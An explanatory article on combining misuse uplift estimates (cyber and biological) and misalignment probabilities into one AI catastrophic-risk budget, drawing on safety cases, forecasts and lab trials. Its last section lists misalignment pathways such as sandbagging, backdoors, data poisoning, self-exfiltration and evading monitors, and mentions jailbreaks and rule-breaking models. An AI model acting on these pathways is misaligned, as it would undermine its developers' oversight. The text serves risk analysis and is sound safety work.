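# Combining marginal-uplift and absolute risk figures in one AI safety risk budget

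## What is a risk budget, and what two kinds of figure go into it?

A risk budget sets a limit on the acceptable chance of catastrophe and divides that limit among the routes by which a catastrophe could happen. An AI developer can use one when arguing that a new system is safe enough to train or release, by estimating the risk along each route and comparing the total with the limit. Many of the routes that worry AI safety researchers involve either misuse or misalignment. Misuse is harm that people cause deliberately with the help of an AI system, as when a terrorist group gets a chatbot to troubleshoot its work on a pathogen. Misalignment is an AI system acting towards ends that its developers and users did not intend, up to the point where it escapes their control. Analysts usually state the risk from misuse as marginal uplift, meaning the increase in risk over a world without the system,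 and the risk from misalignment as an absolute probability.

Suppose a developer limits the chance of catastrophe to 1% per year. It reports that its new model adds 0.3 percentage points to the yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack and carries a 0.2% yearly chance of a misalignment catastrophe. Has the developer used half of its limit?

The two figures add up to 0.5, but the 0.3 is the difference between two probabilities, one for a world with the model and one for a world without it, while the 0.2 is a single probability in one world. The developer also hasn't explained what quantity its 1% limit applies to.

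The example is invented, and the 1% is probably its least realistic part. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which reviews AI companies' policies for handling severe risks, scores every company below 25% for defining its risk tolerance in terms outsiders can verify.

### From safety case to budget

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Six UK industries already used safety cases when Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, applied the method to catastrophic risk from AI. In their version, the developer specifies how severe an event must be to count as a catastrophe (they suggest billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths). It then estimates the probability that its AI systems will cause one during the deployment period, and shows that this probability is below a threshold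 such as 0.1%.

"Our system won't cause a catastrophe" is too abstract a claim to test, so the developer breaks it up into threat models. A threat model is a described route from an AI system to a specific severe harm. Among their examples are AI systems that develop weapons of mass destruction, and a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) leaving the company's servers. The developer argues against each route, and if it wants an overall figure it attaches a probability to each and combines them. For two routes A and B, either of which would be a catastrophe, Clymer and colleagues use the standard rule

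P(A or B) = 1 − [1 − P(A | not B)] × [1 − P(B)],

where P(A | not B) is the chance of A given that B does not happen. For small probabilities the rule comes very close to plain addition: with 0.3% and 0.2%, and no dependence between the routes, it gives 0.4994%. Overlap between the routes is therefore a negligible worry at this scale. The difficulty is that the rule takes probabilities as inputs, and the developer's 0.3 is a difference between two of them.

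A ceiling on risk, broken down by threat model, is already most of a budget. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) uses the word "budget" explicitly. It starts from a risk tolerance, a level of risk that a developer commits not to exceed, and proposes that the developer may "spend" this tolerance as it builds models. A company that wants to improve its models' coding, for instance, might set aside a larger share for AI-enabled cyberattacks, because better coding increases that risk. Experts would help set the shares, taking into account the benefits of each capability. If the company cannot put in place the safeguards that its tolerance requires, it has to stop development until it can.

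*Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) has a similar shape, with one overall case that branches into a separate case for each risk domain. There the acceptable level of risk comes from outside the safety case, from a judgement that has already weighed the benefits. The most formal version is in *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for monitoring AI risk continuously. Its total budget is a sum of three maximum allowable risks,

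B = B(datasets) + B(hardware) + B(models),

and a system passes if its estimated risk R is no greater than B. These entries are components of a system, so the formula cannot be carried over directly to misuse and misalignment. It does put in writing what any budget of this kind takes for granted, which is that all the entries are in the same unit.

### Limits on a level and limits on an increase

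A risk budget needs a limit stated as a risk, but most of the limits that AI companies had published by 2024 were capability thresholds. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) distinguish the two in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. A risk threshold is a limit on estimated risk, so it includes both a likelihood and a severity of harm. A capability threshold is something a model can do, such as giving instructions for acquiring a biological weapon, that triggers extra safety measures. Capabilities are easier to test than risk, but they are only a proxy for it, because the amount of harm also depends on how many malicious actors there are, whether they can get access to the model, and how well society has prepared.

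Koessler and colleagues advise companies to define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions, because risk estimates are poor. Past incidents supply little data, so the estimates rest on modelling and expert judgement, and rare events of very large impact are hard to estimate. For now, they would let a risk threshold inform a release decision but not determine it. They also warn that a threshold gives developers an incentive to produce low estimates. A mixed budget may add to that problem if developers can choose which kind of figure to report for each threat model, since they could choose the one that lowers the total.

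One argument for risk thresholds is that very different dangers can share a unit. A company can express the risks of both cyberattacks and biological attacks in expected deaths, for example, and then spread its safety effort consistently between them. Capability thresholds don't allow this, because no one can say what fraction of a limit a model uses up by being able to write malware. The US rocket launch industry once had a limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers (explosive debris, toxic release and blast overpressure). It later switched to a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together, close to the 90 that simple addition gives. Each of the old limits capped the level of risk from the same activity, so the combined total had a clear meaning.

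In Koessler and colleagues' opening example, the likelihood that cybercriminals will use an AI system to cause some amount of economic damage "must not increase by more than Y percentage points". This limit caps an increase in risk, whereas most industrial thresholds cap the level of risk, such as the chance of a catastrophic failure per flight-hour or the yearly chance that a nuclear plant kills a member of the public.

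When AI worsens an existing risk, such as cyberattacks, they think a threshold should usually refer to the increase that AI causes. When AI creates a new risk, as in rogue AI scenarios, they think it should refer to the total level. The developer in the puzzle has followed this advice, but the advice concerns one threshold at a time and doesn't cover what happens when the two kinds of figure are added together.

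The entries also have to cover the same period. Koessler and colleagues suggest that twelve months would fit the business cycle, but they note that a biological weapons project may take several years, so a twelve-month count could miss it. A limit per deployment, like the one Clymer and colleagues describe, has to be converted before it can be compared with a limit per year.

### Marginal risk and its baseline

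The developer's 0.3 is a marginal risk, in percentage points. It is the risk in the world with the system minus the risk in a baseline, which is the world without the system or decision in question. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) applies the same subtraction to a non-catastrophic case, the evaluation of bids for public contracts, where a person working with an AI system replaces two people. The marginal risk there is R(AI + human) − R(human + human), with the two-person procedure as the baseline.

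"A 5% increase" can mean a relative increase or a rise of five percentage points, so the unit matters here. Koessler and colleagues point out that a 5% rise in deaths is far worse for heart attacks than for shark attacks, because heart attacks kill so many more people. If the chance of an attack goes from 1.0% to 1.3%, the relative increase is 30% and the marginal risk is 0.3 percentage points. Only the percentage-point figure could go into a budget with a 1% ceiling.

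For misuse, the marginal risk comes from uplift, the increase an AI system gives to a malicious actor's chance of success or to the resulting harm. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) estimate the risk from attackers who make little or no use of AI, then how much a language model would raise it. They note briefly that the step applies "somewhat differently" to loss of control, where there is no baseline in the ordinary sense.

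*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that safety engineers traditionally distinguish inherent risk, before safeguards, from residual risk, after them. Residual risk is still an absolute level, whereas marginal risk is measured against an alternative scenario that the analyst has to choose.

There are several to choose from. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, list human performance, the state of the world at an earlier date, the company's own previous model and a competitor's model. Two of the options come up again and again in AI safety:

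- A no-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems. Analysts often approximate it by the technology of a fixed date, such as 2023.
- An other-models baseline is a world that already contains the models other developers have released.

Koessler and colleagues found it unclear which baseline should apply, and two years later *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* still describes developers as using a mixture. A moving baseline can lead to risk creep, in which total risk builds up through many steps that each look small. If five successive models each add 0.3 percentage points to the chance of an attack, that chance ends up 1.5 points higher, even though the reported increase for each release was only 0.3.

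### Two meanings of "absolute"

People often call a figure like the developer's 0.2% an absolute risk, to distinguish it from a marginal one. "Absolute" means only that nobody has subtracted a baseline, and two different quantities fit that description.

Total risk is the probability of catastrophe from all sources in a given world, for example "there is a 1.3% chance of a mass-casualty attack somewhere next year". Williams and colleagues use "absolute risk" in this sense. Attributed risk is the probability of a catastrophe that comes about through a given system, whether or not one would have happened anyway, for example "there is a 0.5% chance of a mass-casualty attack next year that makes use of this model". (Koessler and colleagues have a further use of the word. They want increases stated in "absolute, not relative, terms", by which they mean percentage points, so that even a marginal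 risk can be absolute.)

The numbers in those examples all describe the same 1,000 equally likely versions of next year. Without the developer's model, a mass-casualty attack happens in 10 of them, and with the model it happens in 13. In 5 of those 13 the attackers use the model, and in 2 of those 5 an attack would have succeeded later in the year by other means.

| Quantity | How to count it | Value |
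|---|---|---|
| Total risk without the model | 10 years in 1,000 | 1.0% |
| Total risk with the model | 13 years in 1,000 | 1.3% |
| Marginal risk | 1.3% − 1.0% | 0.3 percentage points |
| Attributed risk | 5 years in 1,000 | 0.5% |

Epidemiologists have made the same distinction for decades. *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective* describes an etiologic case as a patient for whom an exposure was a cause of the disease, and an excess case as a patient who would not have had the disease by the end of the study without the exposure. The imagined year has five etiologic attacks and three excess ones. *The methodology of quantitative risk assessment studies* notes that the etiologic and excess fractions "can strongly differ", because the etiologic fraction also includes cases that the exposure only made happen sooner.

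Epidemiology's "attributable risk" is easy to confuse with "attributed risk" as the term is used for AI systems. *Attributable Risk to Assess the Health Impact of Air Pollution* defines attributable risk as the rate among exposed people minus the rate among unexposed people, which makes it a marginal risk, whereas attributed risk involves no subtraction.

The puzzle's 0.2% is most naturally read as an attributed risk, since it concerns a catastrophe caused by this model. A total figure for misalignment would also have to include the risk from every other developer's systems.

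Definitions in the safety case literature sometimes mix attributed and marginal risk. Clymer and colleagues count a catastrophe as caused by a developer's AI systems if it occurs and "would have been unlikely to occur" without the systems' direct involvement. Direct involvement is a matter of attribution, but "unlikely to occur" is a comparison with a baseline. Suppose an attack through the model had a 30% chance of happening anyway. On a plain reading, the definition counts the attack in full, as attributed risk does, while marginal risk includes only 0.7 of it. If the chance was 90%, the definition excludes the attack, but marginal risk still includes 0.1 of it. Koessler and colleagues use a legal test as a minimum, "but for the model, would the harm have occurred?", which would exclude any attack that was going to happen anyway.

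The 1% limit, like the entries, needs a label. If it caps total risk, it would be used up in the imagined year before the developer released anything, because the risk from attacks alone was already 1.0%. Campos and colleagues define risk tolerance differently, as the aggregate risk that society will accept from AI systems. This definition excludes attacks in which AI plays no part but includes every developer's systems, so one company could not treat the whole 1% as its own.

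## How is an uplift figure for misuse worked out?

The developer's 0.3 percentage points are the difference in risk between a world with the model and one without it. Online theft, terrorist plots and laboratory accidents all predate language models, so using the plain yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack as a new model's misuse risk would count that older danger against the model. A model that helped nobody would then score almost as badly as one that helped a little. An attributed risk would also leave out most of the older danger, but it would include attackers who used the model and could have managed just as well with a search engine.

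### Expected harm with and without AI

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, write the subtraction out as a formula. Their aim is to compare the danger thresholds of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which the companies word in very different ways. For cyberattacks and biological weapons they propose expected harm as the common measure, meaning the average damage per year. (For automated AI research they use a threshold on the rate of AI progress instead.)

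They first divide a risk into pathways, such as phishing or ransomware. The expected harm from pathway j is

E[H_j] = N_j × P_j × h_j,

where N_j is the number of attempts per year, P_j is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h_j is the average harm from a success. P_j is often a product in its own right, because an attacker has to get into a network, move through it and so on, and each stage has its own chance of success given the stages before it. The analyst works out E[H_j] with AI and without it, subtracts, and adds up the differences over all the pathways:

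ΔE[H] = Σ_j (N_AI,j × P_AI,j × h_AI,j − N_0,j × P_0,j × h_0,j).

The subscript 0 marks the baseline values. AI could change any of the three terms. In the main calculation, AI increases the number of attempts, and it also increases the chance of success for the three least capable of five attacker tiers. The harm per success stays fixed.

Here is one pathway, ransomware against small firms, with invented numbers:

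| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 10,000 | 15,000 |
| Chance of success | 5% | 8% |
| Harm per success | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Successful attacks per year | 500 | 1,200 |
| Expected harm per year | $100 million | $240 million |

The uplift on this pathway is $140 million per year. The extra attempts alone would have added $50 million, and the better success rate alone would have added $60 million. The remaining $30 million arises because the extra attempts also succeed more often. Estimating the two effects separately and adding them therefore understates the uplift.

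The amount of this harm depends on who can access the model. Anterola and colleagues account for access with a multiplier, which is 1 when anyone can use the model through a public API, lower when the developer vets its customers, and possibly above 1 when the developer publishes the model's weights. The multiplier has to apply to the difference between the harm with the model and the baseline. If vetting reduces exposure to a tenth, the $140 million difference becomes $14 million. Applying the multiplier to the full $240 million would give $24 million, which is well below the baseline and would wrongly imply that a restricted release eliminates three quarters of the ransomware that existed before it. Their general formula leaves some doubt about which quantity they multiply, but their results are consistent only with multiplying the difference.

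Those results are for a model about as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026. Anterola and colleagues estimate that public access to such a model would add $67.9 billion per year to cyber harm. To get below $1 billion, a reference line they take from a California law on catastrophic AI risk, the developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of the public level. Anterola and colleagues describe the attack volumes, success rates and multipliers as illustrative guesses. Their only strong claim is that the added harm from public access stays above $1 billion across the whole range of baselines they consider.

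The $67.9 billion also leaves out companies' use of the same model to find and patch their own weaknesses. A full marginal risk figure would include this, because defenders would have the model too. About 73% of the total comes from low-skill crime such as phishing and commodity malware, where Anterola and colleagues think defensive AI is most mature. If defenders cancelled 75% of that part, the total would fall to about $30.7 billion.

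### The baseline for cyber harm

For cyber, Anterola and colleagues started from a figure for yearly damage worldwide, about $500 billion, and chose values for ten pathways that add up to it, although the formula suggests starting from the number of attempts and working up to a total.

The figure comes from *Global Cybercrime Damages*, a report for the research non-profit GovAI by Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026), who give a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. They reviewed 27 earlier estimates, then built their own from data on security spending and two surveys scaled up to the world, one of UK businesses and one of US individuals. In GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs*, the total consists of roughly $200 billion in direct losses to individuals, $200 billion in losses and response costs for businesses, and $100 billion in additional spending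 on defence. It excludes stolen intellectual property and damaged reputations. The FBI recorded only $16.6 billion of losses in 2024, from 859,532 complaints, and Anterola and colleagues treat that amount as a lower bound.

With a baseline that large, even small relative increases add a lot of damage. A 20% rise in cybercrime would cause $100 billion of extra damage, which GovAI says would cross commonly cited damage thresholds. A 2% rise would add $10 billion, and a 0.2% rise would add $1 billion.

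The uncertainty carries over to the uplift, since every dollar figure in the calculation scales with the baseline. The $67.9 billion becomes about $14 billion at the low end of the interval and about $136 billion at the high end. Anterola and colleagues label the $500 billion a no-AI baseline, but Lukosiute and colleagues set out to estimate current cybercrime, so the figure probably includes some harm that criminals already cause with the help of AI.

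### Why biological weapons get no figure

Anterola and colleagues apply the same method to biological weapons, measuring harm in deaths instead of dollars, but they stop before calculating a final figure. A cyber analyst can check the three terms against breach reports, victim surveys and tests on simulated networks. For a sophisticated biological attack, the historical rate is effectively zero, nobody has observed an attacker complete the whole process, and the death toll is hypothetical. Experts can still give estimates, but there is no record of attacks to test them against.

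Tests of AI models don't fill the gap. Anterola and colleagues divide an attack into six stages, from choosing an agent to evading detection. Models have reached the ceiling on written questions about planning, and the best ones score about 52% on a virology troubleshooting test, compared with roughly 22% for experts. No agreed test exists for preparing and delivering a weapon, where the barriers are mostly physical or a matter of hands-on skill. Anthropic's trials with human participants come closer to testing the whole process. They measured an uplift in protocol scores of 1.82 times for Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 times for Opus 4.5, but the samples were small and no other company runs trials of this type.

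A ratio like 1.97 also doesn't show how large the risk is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker has a 50% chance of making a workable plan and then a 0.02% chance of completing all the remaining steps, so the whole attempt has a 0.01% chance of success. If a model raises the chance of a workable plan to 100%, the chance of success doubles to 0.02%. The uplift ratio is 2, but the figure to enter in a risk budget is the increase per attempt, which is 0.01 percentage points.

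The multiplication can also make the risk look too small if the analyst models only one of several ways an attacker could try to get materials. If two independent routes each work 10% of the time, at least one works 19% of the time.

Anterola and colleagues specify a future threshold that would trigger when simulations show the chance of a successful attack rising by a preset factor, such as two, with the increase concentrated in the physical stages. The stage-by-stage estimates needed for the simulations don't exist yet.

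### An uplift model built on the attacker's time

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) bases its estimate on how long an attacker is willing to keep trying. It concerns a hypothetical AI assistant that, without safeguards, could help a novice cause large-scale harm. The paper defines a novice as someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and an attempt as a project that lasts more than two weeks.

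The inputs come from three places:

- Experts on the threat estimate the number of attempts per year (a), how long attackers persist (a probability density f(t) over time t), the average damage from a success (D), and the chance of success after time t without the assistant, p_none(t).
- Tests of the assistant's capabilities help the experts draw the same curve for an assistant with no safeguards, p_pre(t), and estimate how many harmful requests an attacker would make per day (Q).
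- A red team, a group the developer pays to attack its own safeguards, measures the time it takes to get r harmful requests past them, E(r).

The red team's result gives the curve for the assistant that the developer actually plans to release:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q).

An attacker who makes 10 requests a day needs 90 days to make 900 of them. If getting those requests past the safeguards costs another 90 days, then after six months this attacker is where an attacker with an unguarded assistant would have been after three. The expected yearly damage in each world is

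R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt,

with that world's curve in place of p, and the output of the model is the uplift U = R_post − R_none.

As an invented example, take ten attempts per year, half of which last one month and half six months:

| | Success after one month | Success after six months | Average | Expected successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.01 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 0.2% | 1.8% | 1.0% | 0.10 |
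| Assistant with safeguards | 0% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0.03 |

If a success causes $100 billion of damage on average, the uplift is 0.02 × $100 billion, or $2 billion per year. Without safeguards, it would be $9 billion.

The published formula for R_none uses the curve p_pre where the definitions call for p_none. Used as printed, it would compare the guarded assistant with the unguarded one, and the example would come out at minus $7 billion.

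The baseline can be read in two ways. Clymer and colleagues describe it in one place as a world where "the AI assistant is not deployed", which could still contain other companies' assistants, and in another as a world with no AI assistant deployed. They also call it the existing level of risk, which fits a world that contains the other assistants.

They list six assumptions and say that some are false but that a developer can make all of them conservative. One is that the number of attempts is fixed, so AI helps only people who would have tried anyway. Anterola and colleagues, by contrast, count extra attempts as part of the harm. Another assumption is that attackers make the same requests however long it takes to get round the safeguards. Under this assumption, very strong safeguards would leave attackers worse off than if they had ignored the assistant, and the uplift would be negative.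 A real attacker would give up on the assistant, so an analyst should not let p_post fall below p_none.

The estimate also changes after release, because users keep finding jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards). Clymer and colleagues have the developer rerun the evaluation continuously and fix problems within a month. In a simulated worst case where every safeguard suddenly fails, the yearly rate of harm took three months to cross the developer's threshold, because attackers need time to exploit the failure. The estimate is therefore a rate at a given moment, and a budget for a whole year would need the average over the year.

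### A laboratory trial of novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of novices in a real laboratory, which provides some of the evidence that the success curves in these models need. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. They randomly gave 77 of them access to the internet and to the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and gave the other 76 the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without instruction on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial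 tested something closer to Clymer and colleagues' unguarded assistant than to a product on sale.

The preregistered main outcome was completing the three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with language models completed them (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.759).

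Entering this result in a budget as zero would be a mistake. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without language models and 40.4% with them, and with so few successes the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds. Other measures suggest a small benefit. In cell culture, 68.8% of the language-model group succeeded against 55.3% of the internet group (P = 0.059), and the language-model group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked.

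After seeing the results, the team pooled the five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that success on a typical task was about 1.4 times as likely with a language model. The 95% credible interval, which has a 95% probability of containing the true ratio under the statistical model, runs from 0.74 to 2.62. For the three core tasks together, the ratio is 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35. Multiplying the internet group's 6.6% success rate by the core-task ratio gives an uplift of about 2 percentage points, with an interval from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 9. The raw counts give a loss of 1.4 points, so the sign of the uplift depends on which analysis a developer picks.

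Participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the steps into one project, all of which an attacker would have to do. On the other hand, the newest model in the trial dates from August 2025, and Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable worst-case estimate for frontier models.

### From laboratory skill to a yearly risk

The trial measures the share of novices who can do certain tasks, and most people who could do them would never try to start an epidemic. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimates what is missing. He considers lone attackers and very small groups who engineer a virus, and combines six quantities:

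- the number of people at a given level of training
- the share who could make the virus in a laboratory
- the share whom someone would still catch or stop
- the share who would try in a given year
- the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic
- the number of deaths if it does.

Righetti then supposes that a future trial finds that AI enables an additional 10% of people with a science or engineering degree to synthesise influenza, and that AI can also help plan an attack. Under these assumptions, the yearly chance of an epidemic from such an attack rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, an increase of 0.85 percentage points, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 per year. Part of the increase comes from his assumption that the share of graduates who try would double, an effect that Clymer and colleagues leave out. Eleven reviewers (six subject experts and five forecasters with strong track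 records) gave medians of 0.1% and 0.6%, an increase of 0.5 points. The ranges are very wide, and Righetti's own 90% interval for the world with AI goes from 0.15% to 13%.

It's also possible to skip the chain and ask people for the final probability. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters. They estimated the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028, and how that chance would change if AI reached certain capabilities. These are the median expert's answers:

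| Scenario | Yearly risk | Difference from baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% | none |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% | 1.2 points |
| AI enables 50% of non-experts to synthesise influenza | 1.25% | 0.95 points |
| The same influenza scenario, with safeguards | 0.4% | 0.1 points |

The safeguards are that AI companies keep model weights closed and guard against jailbreaking, and that makers of synthetic DNA are legally required to screen their customers and orders. Together they remove about nine tenths of the increase. An AI developer controls only some of these, so it couldn't enter 0.1 in its budget based on its own safeguards alone.

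The 0.3% forecast is unconditional, so it includes the effect of whatever AI the experts expected to exist in 2028. It is not a no-AI baseline, and the true difference from a world without AI could be larger. Most participants thought AI wouldn't match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, according to tests that the Forecasting Research Institute ran with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. If the experts' conditional forecasts were right, their baseline was out of date soon after they gave it.

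A later survey casts some doubt on the conditional forecasts. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 experts and forecasters to predict the results of the Hong trial and the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. Although o3's result on the virology test was already out, the median forecast of outbreak risk was still 0.3%, far below the conditional forecast of 1.5%. The panel and the exact question were different, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that people raise their forecasts less when a capability arrives than they say they will beforehand.

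The same survey gives a rough way to convert laboratory task success into outbreak risk. The median forecaster had expected 27% of the language-model group to finish the core tasks. After learning that only 5.2% did, the 65 people who answered a second time lowered their median estimate of outbreak risk from 0.3% to 0.2%. Parry and colleagues also asked them to imagine a future trial in which 25% succeed with language models and 5% without, and the median estimate rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. A gain of 20 percentage points in task success therefore raised the estimated yearly risk by 0.4 points, so a developer that entered the 20 points directly in its risk budget would overstate the risk about fiftyfold. The survey's definition of an outbreak includes laboratory accidents, so some of the 0.4 points may not come from misuse.

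### Getting to percentage points of catastrophe risk

Only some of these figures are in the unit that a budget with a 1% limit requires.

| Figure | What it is | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| $67.9 billion of added cyber harm (Anterola and colleagues) | Expected loss per year | The share of the loss that comes from catastrophic events, and how often they happen |
| Output of the 2025 uplift model (Clymer and colleagues) | Expected loss per year | The expected number of successes, converted to a probability |
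| 5.2% against 6.6% (Hong and colleagues) | Task success among novices | How many people could try, how many would, and how often an attempt becomes an epidemic |
| 0.3% rising to 1.5% (Forecasting Research Institute) | Yearly probability | Subtraction, and the part of the increase that one developer's model causes |

The conversion is simple for the invented numbers in the uplift model because every success is a catastrophe. With the assistant, ten independent attempts have an average success chance of 0.3% each, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.997¹⁰, or 2.96%. Without it, the average is 0.1%, and the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.999¹⁰, or 1.00%. The misuse entry would be the difference, 1.96 percentage points.

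The ransomware example can't go through the same steps. There are hundreds of successful attacks per year with or without AI, so the chance of at least one is practically 100% in both cases, and the difference is zero even though the damage has gone up by $140 million. The expected loss can't be converted directly into a chance of catastrophe either, because a loss of $1 billion could come from 10,000 thefts of $100,000 each, which add nothing to that chance, or from a 1% chance of a $100 billion disaster, which adds a full percentage point. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that most of their cyber total comes from crimes far too small to be catastrophes. A developer would have to model the rare, very large attacks separately before cyber could be entered in the budget.

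Even a yearly probability needs to use the same severity threshold as the developer's risk limit. The Forecasting Research Institute's survey asked about epidemics that kill more than 100,000 people. If the developer's 1% limit covers any event that kills thousands, the survey's 1.2-point uplift leaves out any added risk of attacks that kill 5,000 or 50,000, so the misuse entry is too low.

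## How is a probability of catastrophe from misalignment worked out?

The developer's other entry, a 0.2% yearly chance of a misalignment catastrophe, involves no subtraction. No AI system has yet caused a catastrophe by acting against its developers' intentions, so there is no yearly rate to start from, unlike for cybercrime. Analysts also assume that harm such as a model escaping from its developer requires the model itself, whereas terrorists can attack without a chatbot. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report*, a February 2026 assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, excludes threats in which "intentional harmful actions by humans play a central role", so nothing it covers could happen without the model.

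This reasoning fits an escape better than most other misalignment scenarios. A human engineer can also fake a test result or leave a weakness in the code, so a company that hands this work to a model replaces one risk of sabotage with another. The catastrophe that sabotage might lead to could also happen without sabotage.

### Anthropic's model of August 2026

In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic breaks misalignment risk down into factors. The report covers Claude Mythos 5 and Model 2, a slightly more capable system that Anthropic keeps for internal use. The blogger thezvi quotes much of the argument and goes through it claim by claim in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

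The threat is that a model with powerful tools and permissions inside an organisation uses them to exploit, manipulate or tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions, in a way that "raises the risk of future significantly harmful outcomes". Anthropic lists eight pathways:

1. holding back effort across safety research in general, which researchers call sandbagging
2. undermining particular pieces of safety research
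3. planting backdoors in code for future misaligned models to use
4. poisoning the training data of future models
5. copying itself out of the company and operating on its own (self-exfiltration)
6. running inside the company for a long time without authorisation
7. undermining research at other large AI developers
8. undermining decisions in major governments.

Anthropic defines a single computation as misaligned if it could plausibly affect the output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would consider it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the model's constitution (Anthropic's public statement of how Claude should behave). The definition excludes honest mistakes.

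The risk is then the total expected catastrophic harm from such computations, after safeguards have prevented what they can. Anthropic sets aside two parts of this total as low: misalignment that someone engineers on purpose, and harm through pathways outside the list. It divides the rest into three kinds of misalignment. Known misalignment is any form that Anthropic has reason to think exists. Unknown pervasive misalignment would be severe and appear across a broad range of inputs. Unknown context-dependent misalignment would be severe too, but would appear only in conditions narrow enough for tests to miss. For each kind i, the risk is

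R_i = P_i × H_i × U_i,

where P_i is the probability that this kind of misalignment occurs, H_i is the expected harm if it does, and U_i is the fraction of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. These are Anthropic's verdicts on the factors:

| Kind of misalignment | Probability (P) | Expected harm (H) | Unprevented fraction (U) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High | Low | Low |
| Unknown, pervasive | Very low | No verdict | Somewhat low |
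| Unknown, context-dependent | Low, taken together with harm | Low, taken together with probability | Low |

The known kind has a high probability because Anthropic has already seen examples, such as models that break rules to finish a task.

The product is an expected harm, so it needs the same conversion as the cyber figures before it can go into a budget with a 1% limit. The simplest way is to count every catastrophe as one unit of harm. H then becomes the chance of a catastrophe if nothing intervenes, and the product is a probability. With invented numbers:

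| Kind of misalignment | P | H | U | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 100% | 0.2% | 20% | 0.04% |
| Unknown, pervasive | 0.2% | 20% | 50% | 0.02% |
| Unknown, context-dependent | 10% | 2% | 20% | 0.04% |
| Total | | | | 0.10% |

### How capability, disposition and safeguards combine

P depends mainly on how the model tends to behave. H depends on its capabilities, because a model that can't carry out a long plan can't do much damage. U depends on the safeguards.

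In the Opus 4.6 report, Anthropic made four claims about disposition and capability:

- Its normal training is unlikely to produce a model with coherent dangerous goals.
- Its tests found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6.
- The model is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the tests.
- The model has limited ability to reason in ways that people can't read, or to carry out complex long-term plans.

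As part of the evidence for the training claim, Anthropic had an earlier model, Opus 4.5, score each training environment from 0 to 100 for how strongly it might reward seeking power. None scored above 18, apart from a few where the scoring failed. These scores rate the environments, and there is no known way to convert them into a probability that the trained model seeks power.

The August report starts from a more general form of the claims about hiding. Claim 1 is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight Anthropic relies on. The claim matters because finding no evidence of a dangerous disposition is only reassuring if the model couldn't have hidden one. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail without it, as thezvi notes.

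The factors are therefore not independent. If a model can hide what it is doing, a dangerous disposition is more likely to have gone unnoticed, and the safeguards are also less likely to catch the harm. Suppose that strong covert capabilities would raise the invented total from 0.10% to 1.3%, and that there is a one-in-ten chance the model has them. The estimate becomes

0.9 × 0.10% + 0.1 × 1.3% = 0.22%.

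More than half of this comes from the case where Claim 1 is false.

Anthropic's case for its safeguards rests partly on the argument that a model trying to cause serious harm would probably need many attempts, and that people or automated monitors would probably notice at least one and act on it. If a plan takes 20 attempts and each has a 10% chance of discovery, the chance of discovering at least one is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, assuming the attempts are independent. A model that could tell which of its actions receive scrutiny would be more likely to avoid discovery than this calculation suggests. The need for repeated attempts also offers less protection against self-exfiltration, where a single success may be irreversible. Anthropic argues that it would probably catch an escape, or limit the damage before it became catastrophic, but thezvi doubts both parts of that argument.

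### The result is a word

Anthropic rates the overall risk as "low". It thinks its claims about the eight pathways would support "very low", but rates the risk one step higher because recent cybersecurity incidents have made it less certain. It has not published a number for either rating, and thezvi doubts that the words have strict definitions.

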